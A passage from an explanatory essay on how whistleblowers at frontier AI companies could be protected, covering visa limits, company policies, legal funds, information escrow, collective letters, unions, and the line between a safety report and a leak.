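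The law protects only workers who report breaches of the programme's own rules, such as those on wages. Priya, the invented safety researcher on an H-1B, couldn't lawfully be punished for reporting that her company paid her less than it had promised the government, but this law wouldn't protect her if she reported that its new model could help someone build a biological weapon. Another rule lets immigration officials overlook a gap in a worker's status after retaliation, but it has the same limit.

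Another form of relief for noncitizen workers in labour disputes has been deferred action, a temporary decision not to deport someone, which can come with permission to work. In January 2023 the Department of Homeland Security set up a quicker way to request it for workers who had a labour agency's support. It is unreliable protection for a researcher in 2026, because no statute guarantees it and the current administration can refuse requests at its discretion or stop considering them without asking Congress.

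California forbids employers to use threats about immigration status to punish people for exercising their labour rights. But firing an H-1B worker automatically starts the grace period, so the company doesn't need to make a threat.

Gitau and colleagues propose a better remedy. Visa holders who made a credible case that they had lost their status through retaliation could stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending, without having to win it first. This could remove most of the visa term from the formula for the people it covered. It would also tempt workers who expected to be laid off to file weak reports beforehand, so officials would need to check the evidence properly and quickly.

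### What companies promise

Companies can lower p without waiting for legislators. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, without publishing its own. These grades predate SB 53, which requires every frontier developer in California to tell covered employees about their rights.

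A good score for a policy is weak evidence of how the company treats people who use it. OpenAI had a published policy against retaliation when it dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and whether those dismissals were retaliation is still unsettled. Publishing a policy still helps somewhat, because staff can check whom it allows them to contact before they do so, and outsiders can hold the company to it.

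A promise would protect employees better if breaking it automatically cost the company money. A company could agree in its employment contracts that if it dismissed someone within six months of their making a safety report, their shares would keep vesting until an independent investigator had reviewed the case. A six-month review would be worth $600,000 to Tom. The company would also have a reason to finish the review quickly and to put its evidence in writing, which OpenAI doesn't seem to have done for Korbak. Nothing public suggests that any frontier AI company offers such a term.

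### Lawyers, grants and a second opinion

Legal fees are another loss that the expected-cost formula leaves out. AIWI lists several defence funds, including one run by LASST, that offer AI insiders free lawyers or grants. Each fund decides case by case whom to help and how much to pay, so a researcher can't know in advance whether they will get help. A fund that approved people before they spoke out would do more to reduce fear.

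Early legal advice may be more useful than money. AIWI's guide to past insiders' stories recommends getting it before raising a concern, even internally, because the first step can determine which protections apply. For example, a lawyer could advise a worried researcher in California to contact a manager or the attorney general before calling METR.

AIWI also runs Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. This could help the half of AIWI's survey respondents who weren't confident they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious risk. Some would learn that they had misunderstood a harmless result, and would not risk their careers over it.

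Psst, a nonprofit that supports technology whistleblowers, offers an online "safe" where people can deposit what they know. If several people deposit similar concerns, Psst can connect them so they can decide together what to do. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic analysed this idea in 2012 under the name "information escrow". An escrow lowers p because nobody has to speak first, and it makes each account more credible.

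Psst's matching of deposits works much better when many people know about the problem. If each person who knows has a 10% chance of making a deposit, the chance of at least two deposits is 61% when 20 people know and only 8% when five do. Frontier companies keep their most sensitive work to small groups, so the gravest concerns may be the least likely to be matched. People also have to trust Psst with the information, and an employer could treat the deposit itself as a leak.

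Grants and alternative jobs would reduce the remaining losses. A one-year grant of $200,000 would replace all the pay that the researcher in the earlier example lost while looking for a job, but that pay was only 6% of a $3.2 million loss. The same grant would cover two thirds of the $300,000 that the junior researcher stood to lose, leaving aside the visa. Grants therefore help most when a researcher has little equity. A job at an evaluator or government institute with guaranteed access to unreleased models would do more for researchers who mainly fear losing the work. Such jobs exist, but the companies still control most of the access.

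### Safety in numbers

Collective action lowers p directly. Suppose that a company could fire at most five of the people who sign a letter, that it picks them at random, and that each person fired would lose $3.2 million.

| Number who sign | Highest risk to each | Highest expected cost to each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | $3.2 million |
| 20 | 25% | $800,000 |
| 100 | 5% | $160,000 |
| 320 | 1.6% | $50,000 |
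| 1,000 | 0.5% | $16,000 |

A researcher who would accept an expected cost of $50,000 to be heard should sign if at least 319 others will. If 320 researchers would each accept that cost, they could all sign, but none would want to go first. Withholding the names until there are 320 solves this, but the signers have to trust whoever keeps the list, because a leak with only 40 names on it would endanger all 40.

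A real company wouldn't choose at random. If it fired the five people it thought had organised the letter, their risk would be 100% and everyone else's would be zero, although the average would still be 1.6%. Having many signatories therefore gives the least protection to the organisers, who need it most. They are safer if the company can't easily replace them.

American labour law protects two or more employees who jointly seek better working conditions, whether or not they have a union, though it excludes supervisors. A letter demanding protection from retaliation is probably covered, but one that only says a model is dangerous may not be. California forbids employers to control their workers' political activities, and its Supreme Court held in 1979 that these include supporting a cause. The "pacing the frontier" letter asked the US government to act, so signing it was arguably political.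 The rule on political activities is in the same chapter as the general whistleblower law, so section 98.6 may also stop another Californian company from rejecting an applicant for signing the letter.

A union contract could protect dissenters more than any of these measures. American union contracts usually let an employer dismiss someone only for "just cause", which an independent arbitrator can review. Under such a contract, OpenAI would have had to show an arbitrator what Korbak did wrong, even though no whistleblower law covered his contact with METR. No frontier AI company in California appears to have such a contract. The Alphabet Workers' Union has members at Google but doesn't negotiate contracts for the company's American engineers. In London, about 300 Google DeepMind employees were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union in April 2025, the Financial Times reported, partly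 over military uses of the company's AI.

A union would least help well-paid star researchers, who can negotiate for themselves and may see little need for one. Programme managers and junior staff would gain more, but only if the stars joined too, because a strike by easily replaced employees would put little pressure on the company.

### Telling a report from a leak

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets. A stolen model could help a hostile government or a criminal, and a description of an unfixed security flaw helps attackers find it. Details of a new design can be worth a lot of money to a competitor. Leaks can also reduce safety, because a company that stops trusting its staff will show sensitive results to fewer of them, leaving fewer people able to notice a danger.

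Most whistleblower laws distinguish a report from a leak by who received it. Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* divides disclosures into those made to the employer, to a government body and to the public, and counts the press and all other outsiders as the public. These categories are simple to apply, but they put METR in the same group as newspapers. OpenAI had invited METR to investigate and could control what METR published, so telling it something carried much less risk than telling a journalist.

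Legal protection also depends on what a person reveals. California's general whistleblower law doesn't stop an employer from acting against someone who breaks the confidentiality of trade secrets. Almost any useful fact about an unreleased model could be a trade secret, so a company might use this exception against an honest report. SB 53's whistleblower section has no such exception. A 2016 federal law also gives people immunity for revealing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. This immunity again excludes disclosures to evaluators and reports of dangers that break no law.

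A fairer test would be whether the recipient had a duty to keep the information confidential and whether the employee shared more than the recipient needed. A researcher who shows an evaluator the logs of an accident would pass, but one who sends a friend at another organisation the design of an unreleased model would fail, even if sincerely worried about the model. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, which would count in his favour if the records confirm it.

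For invited evaluators, the company could settle most of this before the work begins by agreeing to a written list of what its staff may share. An employee who kept to the list could fully answer an accusation of leaking, and if one went slightly beyond it by mistake, the company would correct them before imposing any punishment. But the company would write the list and could leave out whatever embarrassed it. The evaluator would therefore need the right to publish any refusal of a request, and the employee would need the right to take the missing information to a regulator.
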